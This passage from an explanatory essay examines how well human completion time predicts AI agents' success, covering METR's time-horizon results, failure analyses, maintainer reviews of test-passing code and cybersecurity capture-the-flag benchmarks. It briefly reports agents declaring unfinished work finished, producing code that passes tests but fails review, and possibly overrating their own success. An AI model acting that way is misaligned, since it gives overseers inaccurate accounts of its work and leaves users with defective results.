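Zhao separates the two by comparing how often an agent succeeds once with how often it succeeds twice on the same task. If the hazard is constant within a task, two successful one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one successful two-hour run, so the chance of two successes at a given length should equal the chance of one success at twice that length. A falling hazard would make double successes rarer than this, and a rising hazard would make them more common.

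As a rough illustration, if GPT-5 has an even chance on the third of tasks where its results were mixed, it succeeds on 50% of single runs, and two runs on the same task both succeed about 42% of the time. A logistic curve with a slope of 0.86 gives about 36% for a single run on tasks twice as long. GPT-5 is more consistent than a constant hazard predicts, so these figures don't suggest a falling hazard.

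Zhao applied a more careful version of this test to METR's published runs. None of the models showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the original suite, the results suggested a rising one, even when he compared only runs that METR had launched at different times, which guards against faults that affect a whole batch. A 2026 preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, also suggests a rising hazard. On average, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

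The evidence for a rising hazard is much weaker in Time Horizon 1.1. Zhao could test five strong models with runs from different batches, and only three showed it. When he used only tasks with measured human times, none of ten models did. His method also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, which the data can't confirm. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. METR's tasks differ in subject and messiness, so the results depend heavily on which kinds of task happen to be common at a given length.

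Interpreting the result as a rising hazard also assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. Without that assumption, Zhao's finding means only that, for a given kind of task, difficulty for the agent grows more than proportionally with human time. Researchers would have to run agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task to find out which interpretation is right.

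Studies that count the agent's own steps also provide evidence against the idea that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares ten models over 23,392 attempts. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If its risk of failure per step were constant, it would have succeeded on about 33% of tasks roughly four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. The study suggests that agents tend to persist with a wrong hypothesis or a bad tool call rather than recover from it.

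The averages from the same study are less clear. Mean success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, then rose slightly to 52.1% on very long ones. The initial drop is smaller than the same calculation would give for a typical model. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a hazard that accelerates from step to step. Neither result transfers directly to METR's curve, because an agent's steps don't correspond to a fixed number of human minutes.

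### What agents do when they fail

Ord's original model assumes that agents rarely recover from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues checked this by reading 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, and assigning each failure one main cause.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
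| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4 failed most often because it repeated failed actions, a problem that almost disappeared with o1. In one debugging task, GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash and never fixed the resulting error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also damaged the file, with misplaced code and duplicated functions, but after several failed repairs it rewrote the whole file and succeeded. An agent that can recover from its mistakes has a longer time horizon, even if it makes as many of them.

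Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, which includes submitting an answer without checking it. Because o1 completed more tasks than GPT-4, the ones it failed were harder, so this doesn't necessarily mean it was more careless. Both models are long out of date, and these counts are mainly of historical interest.

A more recent analysis, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), suggests that agents still struggle to recover from mistakes. It used several language models to classify every mistake in every failed run into 88 categories. When a single first mistake led to the failure, the agent usually either missed it or noticed it but didn't undo it, and the error persisted to the end of the run. In about 43% of failed runs, no single mistake was decisive, and problems built up gradually. Late in a run, agents often checked their work incorrectly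 or declared it finished when it wasn't.

The gradual failures fit poorly with a model in which one bad step ends the attempt. They fit better with a finding from *UltraHorizon* (2025), a test of long exploration tasks, that agents become locked into their early assumptions and habits. The outputs of one model, GLM-4.5, grew steadily less varied as its runs went on. Getting locked in could make the hazard rise during a run, because an agent that has settled on a wrong idea becomes less likely to try another.

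Classifying failures this way involves a good deal of judgement. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) sorts failures from several fields, and its human labellers had an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels agreed with the human ones at 0.84. Small differences between categories therefore mean little, but several of these studies found poor recovery and faulty checking.

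### The messiness score

A task may be harder for a model than its length suggests because of the task itself or because of the particular model. Kwa and colleagues calculated how far each model's success on each task differed from what its time horizon predicted. These differences had an average correlation of 0.38 between pairs of models, so tasks that were unexpectedly hard for one model tended to be unexpectedly hard for others too. These tasks must have something in common that human completion time doesn't measure.

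One candidate is messiness. Two contractors and a researcher supplied the ratings behind the messiness score, in which each of the 16 factors that applies to a task adds one point. Eight of the factors are:

| Factor | A task gets a point if |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | it represents or comes from a real problem that nobody has simplified |
| Limited resource | the agent has to ration something it can't easily replace, such as a fixed number of guesses |
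| Irreversible mistakes | a less able person from the field could easily do permanent damage to their score in the first half of the work |
| Dynamic environment | the surroundings change in important ways even if the agent does nothing |
| Difficult counterfactuals | it is hard to tell whether the agent or something else caused an effect |
| No verification provided | the agent has no ready-made way to check its answer |
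| Information seeking | the agent has to find out things it couldn't be expected to know |
| Novel situation | an unusual constraint makes an otherwise routine task much harder |

The tasks scored 3.2 on average, and none scored above 8. By comparison, Kwa and colleagues would give "write a good research paper" between 9 and 15 points.

On HCAST tasks, each extra messiness point lowered success by about 8 percentage points beyond what the task's length predicted. If length alone predicts a 50% chance of success, a messiness score of 6, nearly 3 points above the average, would reduce that to about 27%. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not (R² = 0.25). The 8-percentage-point figure is a straight-line approximation and fails for tasks far above the average. A research paper could score 12 points above it, which would put the same 50% prediction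 below zero.

Messier tasks also tended to be longer, and very few short tasks had high messiness scores. Some of the drop in success on longer tasks may therefore come from messiness rather than length. Human time would still predict success in a suite where longer tasks are also messier, but it would predict less well for long, tidy tasks or short, messy ones.

Models consistently did worse on messier tasks, but they appeared to improve on them about as fast as on cleaner ones. Among tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the cleaner half, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

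Kwa and colleagues warn that they chose the factors partly because they expected them to lower the performance of models at the time. They also included only factors that should make a task harder. The score may therefore exaggerate the effect of messiness in general, and it may work less well for much older or newer models.

A 2026 analysis of four newer models, *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, found much less. It had GPT-5.4 rate METR's tasks on around 25 factors, such as whether an agent can easily check its score, recover from any mistake or succeed with known methods. After allowing for task length, it compared these ratings with the results of two OpenAI models (GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5). The only factor with a clear effect in the expected direction was whether known methods were enough,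 and that effect was barely significant on one of three measures.

The analysis gives no support for applying the 8-point adjustment to 2026 models, but it doesn't refute the messiness study, because it tested different factors separately instead of adding them up. Its author still thinks agents are much stronger on some kinds of task than others, and blames the weak results partly on crude ratings, errors in the human times and the narrow range of METR's tasks.

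The effect of messiness on an agent can be hard to predict, even for a single task. Kwa and colleagues took an HCAST task that requires finding a fact in a collection of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and removed the report's name from the question. The typical human time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original question called the report the "AR report", but the file used "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the name in the question, found nothing, and then guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely. Chance may explain part of the gain, since there were only about a hundred runs in all, but there was no sign of the drop in success rate that a doubling of human time would predict.

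### Missing feedback and costly attempts

Two of the hardest HCAST tasks for their length require the agent to work out a hidden function that it can test only sparingly. Kwa and colleagues saw a more general problem behind such cases, which is that agents often couldn't tell whether an answer was right without unit tests or another easy way to check it.

How easily an agent can find and undo its mistakes could explain why tasks that take a person the same time (say, two hours) differ so much in difficulty for agents. If an agent can run a test as often as it likes, it can discover a mistake, undo it and try again, so a bad step needn't end the attempt. Agents write code quickly, so dozens of tries may take little time. If the agent gets only a few queries, or gets no sign that the result is wrong, the first error may remain until the end.

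Agents also failed to look for information that would have helped them. In one task, the instructions mentioned a file that documented a programming interface, but agents typically guessed the commands first and opened the file only after an error. In a security task with a file of unknown encoding, even the best models tried one encoding after another, and Kwa and colleagues never saw an agent run the standard command that would have identified it. Guessing does little harm when errors appear immediately and are easy to correct, but it could use up every attempt when attempts are limited.

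The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed that agents do best on software tasks that need few new ideas and can be verified easily and with few resources. The capabilities-spike analysis tested a version of this and found no clear effect within METR's suite. Every task in the suite has automatic scoring, so the tasks may vary too little in ease of verification for an effect to be detected.

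The essay's author suspects that agents also do better on tasks close to those in their training, especially when they already know the methods in detail. If so, a developer could make an agent much better at one kind of eight-hour task by training it on similar ones, without changing how long those tasks take humans.

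## How well human time predicts success on software and other computer tasks

On METR's original suite, human completion time accounts for most of the variation in models' average success across tasks. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the models' average success on each task against the logarithm of its human time. They report an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of 0.83 in one place and about 0.80 in another.

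The fitted line for average success drops by 7 percentage points per unit of log time. If one unit is a doubling of time, the line falls from nearly 100% on two-second questions to about 4% on eight-hour tasks.

### What the R² measures

Each data point in this fit is one task, with its success rate averaged over all the models. Averaging smooths out luck in individual runs and the peculiarities of individual models, so the points lie closer to the line. It also hides how each model performs. If the best eight of 16 models always complete a task and the other eight never do, the task's average is 50% and it may lie exactly on the line, even though no model has a 50% chance of completing it.

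The wide range of task lengths raises the R² further. If a straight line has slope *b* and the points scatter around it with variance *s*², then:

R² = *b*²*V* / (*b*²*V* + *s*²)

Here *V* is the variance of the logarithm of human time. For tasks spread evenly over *L* doublings, *V* is *L*²/12, so it shrinks quickly as the range narrows. As a rough illustration, suppose an R² of 0.83 comes from tasks spread evenly over 15 doublings, from 2 seconds to about 18 hours. With the same slope and scatter, R² would be about 0.35 for tasks between 15 minutes and 8 hours, and about 0.16 for tasks between 1 and 8 hours.

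The scatter varies with task length. Nearly all models since GPT-3.5 complete nearly all the SWAA questions, and most fail nearly all the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks, so these two groups determine the ends of the line. In the middle, such as when choosing between a two-hour task and a four-hour one, human time is much less informative than one would expect from the 0.83.

Other models' results on a task can help predict part of what human time does not. Kwa and colleagues found that the success rates of two models across tasks had an average correlation of about 0.73, which fell to 0.38 after they allowed for task length and each model's ability. Human time therefore explains much of why different models fail the same tasks, but the remaining correlation means that an evaluator who knows similar models failed a two-hour task should lower their forecast for the next model.

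For a single model, even the average success in a range of lengths can be far from the fitted curve. The online critique *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes, completed about 60% (±15 percentage points) of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but none of those that take two to four hours. The logistic curve implied by the model's 50% and 80% horizons gives about 41% for the middle of the first range and 26% for the middle of the second. The 59-minute figure is therefore a compromise between results above the curve and results below it. The critique objects to drawing large conclusions about AI progress from just 14 tasks, by its count.

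### A replication on SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that METR did not design. It has 500 real issues, mostly bugs, from 12 public Python projects. The agent changes the project's code, and automated tests check the result. OpenAI published this version in 2024 after people had screened the issues for unclear descriptions and unfair tests.

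Annotators estimated the human times for these issues by sorting each issue into one of four ranges, according to how long they thought an engineer would need after a few hours of getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues turned each range into a single number by taking the geometric mean of its ends, using 16 hours as the upper limit for the longest range. They then hired baseliners to try six of the issues.

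| Annotated range | Time used in the analysis | Times of METR's baseliners |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 minutes | not checked |
| 1 to 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 to 3 hours on both issues |
| Over 4 hours | 8 hours | not checked |

Three of the four baseliners on the "under 15 minutes" issues took longer than 15 minutes. The geometric mean of their times was 33 minutes, more than eight times the figure used in the analysis. For the two longer issues, the average was 132 minutes, close to the assumed 120.

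The 50% time horizons of six models from late 2023 through 2024 again grew roughly exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own suite.

| Model | Horizon on METR's suite | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
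| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

Underestimating human completion times only for the easy issues would make progress look too fast. Suppose models improve over ten months from completing half of the 33-minute issues to completing half of the 132-minute ones, so their horizon doubles twice, or once every five months. If the analysis puts those issues at 3.9 and 120 minutes, the horizon seems to have doubled almost five times, or about once every two months.

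The horizons in the table partly fit this explanation. The two weakest models have horizons seven to eight times shorter on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's suite, about the size of the error that the baseliners found, while o1's horizon is slightly longer on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o fits badly, because it is about as weak as the November 2023 GPT-4 on METR's suite but its two horizons differ by a factor of only 1.5. The correction rests on four baselines, too few to attribute the whole difference in growth rate to rating errors. The replication is better evidence that models' horizons also grow exponentially on real repairs than it is for any particular doubling time.

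OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen some of its problems during training, and recommends a different one. OpenAI also audited 138 issues that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 issues, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's page on its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

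Both problems weaken the link between human time and model success. As with HCAST's public tasks, a model may remember the solution to even a long task. And if a test rejects correct code, even an excellent model will fail an issue that a person could fix quickly, unless it happens to write the particular solution the test expects. Faulty tests matter most for the strongest models, because they fail for few other reasons.

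### Price as a substitute for time

SWE-Lancer, another OpenAI benchmark, contains about 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork that paid more than $1 million in total. If clients pay more for jobs that take longer, a model should do worse on the expensive ones. But in its July 2025 comparison of benchmarks, METR found no significant correlation between o1's success on a job and the job's price range. This surprised METR because the jobs seem to require much the same skills as HCAST and SWE-bench Verified. In the later note on the limits of the time horizon, a METR researcher still calls price a decent proxy for engineers' hours and says he doesn't know why it failed to predict success.

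A job's price is its hours multiplied by an hourly rate, which can depend on the client's urgency, the rarity of the skill and wages in the worker's country. Clients may also fix a price before anyone knows how long the job will take. Suppose hours and hourly rates vary independently and by the same amount on a logarithmic scale. Hours would then account for half of the variation in price. If hours alone predicted success with an R² of 0.5, price would predict it with an R² of 0.25.

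That would weaken the relation but not remove it. A large set of jobs should still show it, although comparing a few broad price ranges could miss a modest effect. Price would be useless as a predictor only if rates varied much more than hours, the jobs were of fairly similar length, or expensive jobs were easier for models in some other way. Human time may also predict success poorly on these jobs. Timing people on a sample of cheap and expensive jobs would show which explanation is right. Until then, SWE-Lancer is good evidence against using price to forecast a model's success, but only weak evidence against using human time.

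### Code that passes tests but isn't ready to use

All the results so far depend on automatic scoring. An agent counts as successful if its code passes the tests, even if the project's maintainers would reject it. METR has twice compared the tests with human review.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic scaffold, on 18 issues from two large public projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. METR checked the agent's work using tests it had not seen, which the maintainers had written for their own solutions, and threw out runs in which the agent had found the maintainers' solution online.

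The agent passed these tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points), which is close to what its 59-minute horizon on METR's suite would predict for issues of this length. But METR's researchers reviewed the code from 15 of the runs, only 4 of which had passed the tests, and judged that none of it could be merged into the project without further work.

The reviewers looked for five kinds of problem, and every one of the 15 submissions had at least three of them.

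| Problem | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests mainly showed that the code did what the issue required. It had little bearing on documentation, formatting or the agent's own tests, although four runs are too few to compare the percentages closely. METR's researchers estimated, very roughly, that a person would need an average of 26 more minutes to finish the code that had passed, and an average of 42 minutes across all 15 submissions. The agent's work could therefore save a maintainer time, even though none of it counted as complete.

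The sample was too small to establish how often test-passing code is ready to merge. Even if half of such code were ready, four rejections in a row would happen one time in 16. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and METR made little effort to tune the agent to them.

For a larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, written by five AI models. These covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each pull request.

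Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own earlier decisions. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average under human review than under the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others for breaking other code or not fixing the original problem. When METR counted as a success any solution that the maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the scores were again about half those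 from the tests.

Several choices in the study favoured the models. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault it had found in every test-passing run it reviewed in 2025, and removed stray debugging files from the submissions. Other choices counted against the models, such as allowing each a single attempt, when a human contributor would normally revise a solution after the first comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, so it doesn't present the gap as a permanent limit on what the models can do.

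METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every solution that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 issues and found only one where an acceptable solution had failed. OpenAI's audit found far more faulty tests, but it covered issues that models often failed, while METR's sample was small and not random. If faulty tests are as common as OpenAI reports, some of the solutions that failed in METR's study were acceptable, and the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions is somewhat smaller than the study found.

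### What maintainer review does to the time horizon

METR used the annotated human times to calculate each model's 50% time horizon twice, first with the test results and then with the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
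| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is about six times shorter when measured by maintainer review than by tests. (METR gives the ratio as roughly seven, presumably from unrounded figures.) The ratio ranges from about 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 20 for GPT-5, which had more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models. Dividing a test-based horizon by a fixed number therefore doesn't give a maintainer-based one. The order of the models also changes, since GPT-5 is well ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the tests but level with it under review.

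The exact minutes are not very reliable. SWE-bench Verified has only four ratings for human time, the lowest being 3.9 minutes, so a two-minute horizon is outside the range of the data. The easiest issues probably also take an outsider much longer than their rated time. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the previously accepted human solutions. METR appears to have fitted the curves to the maintainers' decisions without adjusting for this, in which case part of the drop comes from strict or inconsistent reviewing.

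It's also unclear whether models are improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard. The models' adjusted scores rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than their test scores, but the difference was barely significant and mostly disappeared when METR included only models that were the best at their release. The comparison of doubling times was too noisy to be useful. METR is confident only that automatic tests greatly exaggerate the level of the horizon.

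The gap may exist partly because developers can train models on any task that a program can score, and they do so extensively. This could make models especially good at satisfying tests. Documentation and readable code are harder for a program to judge, so models may have had less practice at them. In the note on the limits of the time horizon, METR's researcher argues that it is hard to make gradable benchmark tasks that don't overstate real ability, because they have to be more realistic than the AI companies' own training tasks.

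A test-based horizon of two hours therefore means that the agent's code should pass automatic tests on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. That may be enough for a throwaway script. Code for a large project with strict conventions has to meet further standards, and the human time for a task there should include writing the documentation and responding to reviewers. The difference between passing tests and meeting a project's standards may also help explain an earlier METR trial, in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools, even though the best models of the time could pass the tests on about half of the SWE-bench Verified issues.

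### Comparing kinds of computer work

METR's July 2025 comparison estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, ranging from mathematics competitions to driving. METR ran almost no new experiments for it. When a benchmark published separate scores for easy and hard questions, METR estimated both the horizon and the slope. Otherwise, it assumed a slope and estimated the horizon from the total score. The main comparison excluded benchmarks where success hardly depended on human time.

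METR also corrected for guessing. A model guessing at random has a 25% chance of getting a four-option question right, but a one in a thousand chance on the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. For some benchmarks, METR lengthened the human times to account for failed attempts. If half the people who try a ten-minute question get it right, METR counts it as a 20-minute question, because that is the expected total time until someone succeeds.

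The human times themselves come from very different sources, and most are much rougher than HCAST's.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | Average of two experts' recorded times |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | One METR researcher's attempts at 28 questions |
| Mock AIME | Harder competition mathematics | A guess at how people divide three hours among 15 questions |
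| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | The same researcher's typical times of 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard puzzles |
| OSWorld | Using a computer through its screen | Length of demonstrations, adjusted for human failures |
| WebArena | Using websites | Published records of people doing the tasks |

Despite these differences, the best models had similar time horizons in mathematics, science questions, programming puzzles and METR's own software tasks, from about 50 to 200 minutes in the first half of 2025. These horizons doubled every two to six months. This suggests that METR's software results were not peculiar to HCAST, though the human times are so rough that a twofold or threefold difference between benchmarks would mean little.

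On OSWorld and WebArena, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. Models' poor control of the mouse may be part of the reason. OSWorld's developers examined 550 failures and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the model had planned the right steps. Clicking a button adds almost nothing to the human time, but each click gives the model another chance to fail. METR doubts that this explains the results on WebArena, where models can read a page's underlying structure as text.

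A gap this large can make a forecast badly wrong. If a model has a horizon of 100 minutes on software tasks and 2 minutes on visual computer use, and METR's usual slope of 0.6 per doubling applies to both, its predicted chance of success on a ten-minute task is 88% for software and 20% for visual computer use. Predicting whether an agent can fill in a ten-minute web form therefore requires results from similar work rather than from programming tasks. METR's figures for computer use come from early 2025, so they are now useful mainly for showing how much horizons can differ between kinds of work.

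The differences can be even larger outside office work. METR estimated that the horizon of Tesla's self-driving system was doubling only about every 20 months, counting an hour of driving without human intervention as success on an hour-long task. In the later note, the METR researcher estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### Where longer tasks are hardly harder

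Both the time horizon and the strength of the relation between human time and success vary between benchmarks. Models' success falls much faster as human time increases on LiveCodeBench than on METR's suite. METR suspects that LiveCodeBench's hard puzzles differ from its easy ones in more than length. It roughly estimates that the hard puzzles take people 5 times as long as the easy ones, but they would have to take about 40 times as long for the two slopes to match.

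Human time is a much weaker predictor of success on questions about videos. On the benchmark Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put its 50% horizon at more than 1,000 minutes, which would be a very poor measure of its ability.

Video length is a poor measure of human time because a person can skip to the relevant part. To account for this, METR ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of each video is needed for the answer. Doubling the length of the relevant footage lowered success by less than one percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero. METR's explanation is that longer videos don't require more steps of reasoning, because the question is usually the same length and depends on a few moments in the video.

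On GPQA Diamond, human time seems to have predicted the results of GPT-4 Turbo, which did poorly, but hardly those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did well. The strongest models were not much worse on the questions that took experts longest, so METR couldn't measure their time horizons reliably. Their few failures might come from faulty questions or from gaps in knowledge that have little to do with how long a question takes, and METR proposed a further analysis to find out. On METR's own suite, the slope relating success to human time was about the same at every level of ability among models tested by mid-2025, but none was close to completing the whole suite.

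### Evidence from real use

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) studied how people actually use Anthropic's Claude models, rather than benchmark tasks chosen in advance. It draws on a million conversations from Claude.ai, the company's website and app for the public, and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The data came from November 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 accounted for most of the use.

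Success fell as human completion time rose, as it does on METR's suite. Anthropic (2026) reports that success fell to 50% at about 3.5 hours of human time for the API and about 19 hours for Claude.ai. METR's 50% horizon for the same model is about 2 hours.

Users chose which tasks to give Claude, and they tend to bring work that they expect it to do well, so a ten-hour task in the sample is probably easier for Claude than a typical ten-hour task. They can also split a long job into steps and correct mistakes along the way, so the result measures Claude and a person working together, while METR's agents work alone. The gap between Claude.ai and the API fits this explanation. On Claude.ai, 52% of conversations were collaborations in which the user learned something, gave feedback or refined the work, while most API use was automated. The API figure is also closer to METR's.

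A long conversation may consist of several short, separate tasks, which METR wouldn't count as one long task. Appel and colleagues' sample also covers all kinds of work. Computing and mathematical tasks, most of them coding, made up about a third of the Claude.ai conversations and nearly half of the API records.

The largest weakness is that Claude itself estimated how long a person would have needed for each record and judged whether it had succeeded. Nobody timed a person doing the work, and no tests or maintainers checked the results. If Claude tends to overlook faults in its own work, as METR's reviews might suggest, the success rates will be too high. Claude might also give a longer human time to a conversation full of errors and corrections because the job may look harder, which would strengthen the apparent relation between time and failure. Appel and colleagues compared their measures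 with outside benchmarks and found them directionally accurate, which supports the downward trend more than the 19-hour figure.

The data points here are averages too. Anthropic grouped the records using the US government's O*NET list of occupational tasks and fitted a straight line to the groups. One group, modifying software to correct errors, is the most common use of Claude on both services. It can include anything from fixing a small mistake in one function to reworking a whole program, so the line can't show how well human time would predict the difference in success between those two jobs.

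## How well human time predicts success on cybersecurity tasks

Most cybersecurity benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the agent has to exploit a weakness in a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a secret string, the flag. A flag is either right or wrong, so these tasks avoid the problem of code that passes its tests but no maintainer would accept. However, the human times are generally less trustworthy than METR's. METR paid people to attempt HCAST's security tasks, whereas many other researchers have used competition records or estimates.

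### Competition records, timed experts and estimates

The first-solve time of a CTF challenge is how long the fastest team in a competition took to solve it. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) uses first-solve times to rate 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. These times are based on teams' actual performance, whereas earlier collections relied on points, which organisers assign by judgement before anyone has competed.

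First-solve times are much shorter than a typical expert's time, because each belongs to the fastest of many teams. As a rough illustration, if teams' times on a challenge varied as much as METR's baseliners' times do on a single task, the fastest of 10 teams would usually need less than a third of the typical time, and the fastest of 100 about a seventh. With 100 teams, a challenge that takes a typical team seven hours would therefore get a rating of about one hour.

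If every rating were too short by the same factor, the doubling time would still be right. But competitions differ in how many teams enter and how good those teams are, so a one-hour rating in one competition may not be equivalent to a one-hour rating in another.

Teamwork further distorts first-solve times, which can end up too short or too long. If four people work on a challenge together for an hour, the recorded time is one hour, although one person might have needed up to four. A team may also start a challenge only after finishing others, so the recorded time can include hours of unrelated work.

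Timing experts individually avoids these problems, but it is expensive. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a suite of tasks, over a third of which have recorded expert times. AISI warns that other experts could be faster or slower than the ones it timed. It also has only a few recorded times for its six longest tasks, which matter most for measuring strong models.

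For the remaining tasks, AISI uses experts' estimates, which could be too high or too low. Estimating is even harder for someone outside the field. Peters (2025) says in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* that he is a software engineer by trade and had to rely heavily on AI to estimate times for longer and more complex tasks.

Even recorded times can be nearly useless as a measure of human work if people do other things while the clock runs. *AIRTBench* (2025), a set of security challenges involving AI models, gives average human solution times from under an hour to 2,440 hours, or more than 100 days without a break. The longest averages presumably include a lot of time when people weren't working on the challenge. No model solved the two longest challenges, but three models each succeeded in 10% of their attempts at one rated at about 1,300 hours. These successes are poor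 evidence that the models can do 1,300 hours of human work.

### Cybench, then and now

The first-solve times of Cybench's 40 challenges range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave eight models one attempt at each challenge. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 (17.5%). Together, the models solved 73% of the challenges with first-solve times of up to 11 minutes and none with longer times. Zhang and colleagues concluded that first-solve time is a strong indicator of difficulty for agents.

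This cutoff is much sharper than the gradual decline on METR's suite, but the models were still unreliable below 11 minutes. *Cybench* states that most attempts on these shorter challenges succeeded, but the eight models' scores add up to only 31 successes. For 73% of these challenges to be a whole number, there must have been at least 11 of them, so the models made at least 88 attempts and succeeded in at most about 35%.

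Tight limits on the agents may also have contributed to the cutoff. An agent could take only 15 actions, so no model could solve a challenge that required more. Its memory held only the original instructions and the last three actions. For most models, each action could use up to 6,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) of input and 2,000 of output, or about 120,000 tokens for the whole attempt.

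Zhang and colleagues also tried other scaffolds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and counted the best of three attempts. The scaffolds' effects depended on the model. A more flexible terminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success from 17.5% to 20% but lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 10%. The longest challenge that either model solved without hints still had a first-solve time of 11 minutes.

The best models have since become much better at Cybench. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about 82% of the time on a subset of the benchmark, with one attempt per challenge. Only about a quarter of the challenges in the full set have first-solve times of 11 minutes or less, so the model must have solved many that took the fastest teams much longer. The same post reports that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% on OpenAI's internal CTF benchmark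 in November 2025, up from 27% for GPT-5 in August.

With scores at 82%, Cybench has little room left to distinguish stronger models. Researchers still use it, but under different rules. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran agents three times on each of 39 challenges and let them submit up to three flags per run. Its scores aren't directly comparable with the 2024 results, because agents then had a single attempt and far fewer tokens.

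### Independent estimates of the time horizon

Peters applied METR's method to cybersecurity in mid-2025 as a self-funded project. He combined Cybench with four other datasets to cover tasks that take people from a second to about a day.

| Dataset | Tasks | Range of human times | Source of the times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | Estimates, based on some tasks that Peters timed himself |
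| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | AI-assisted estimates |
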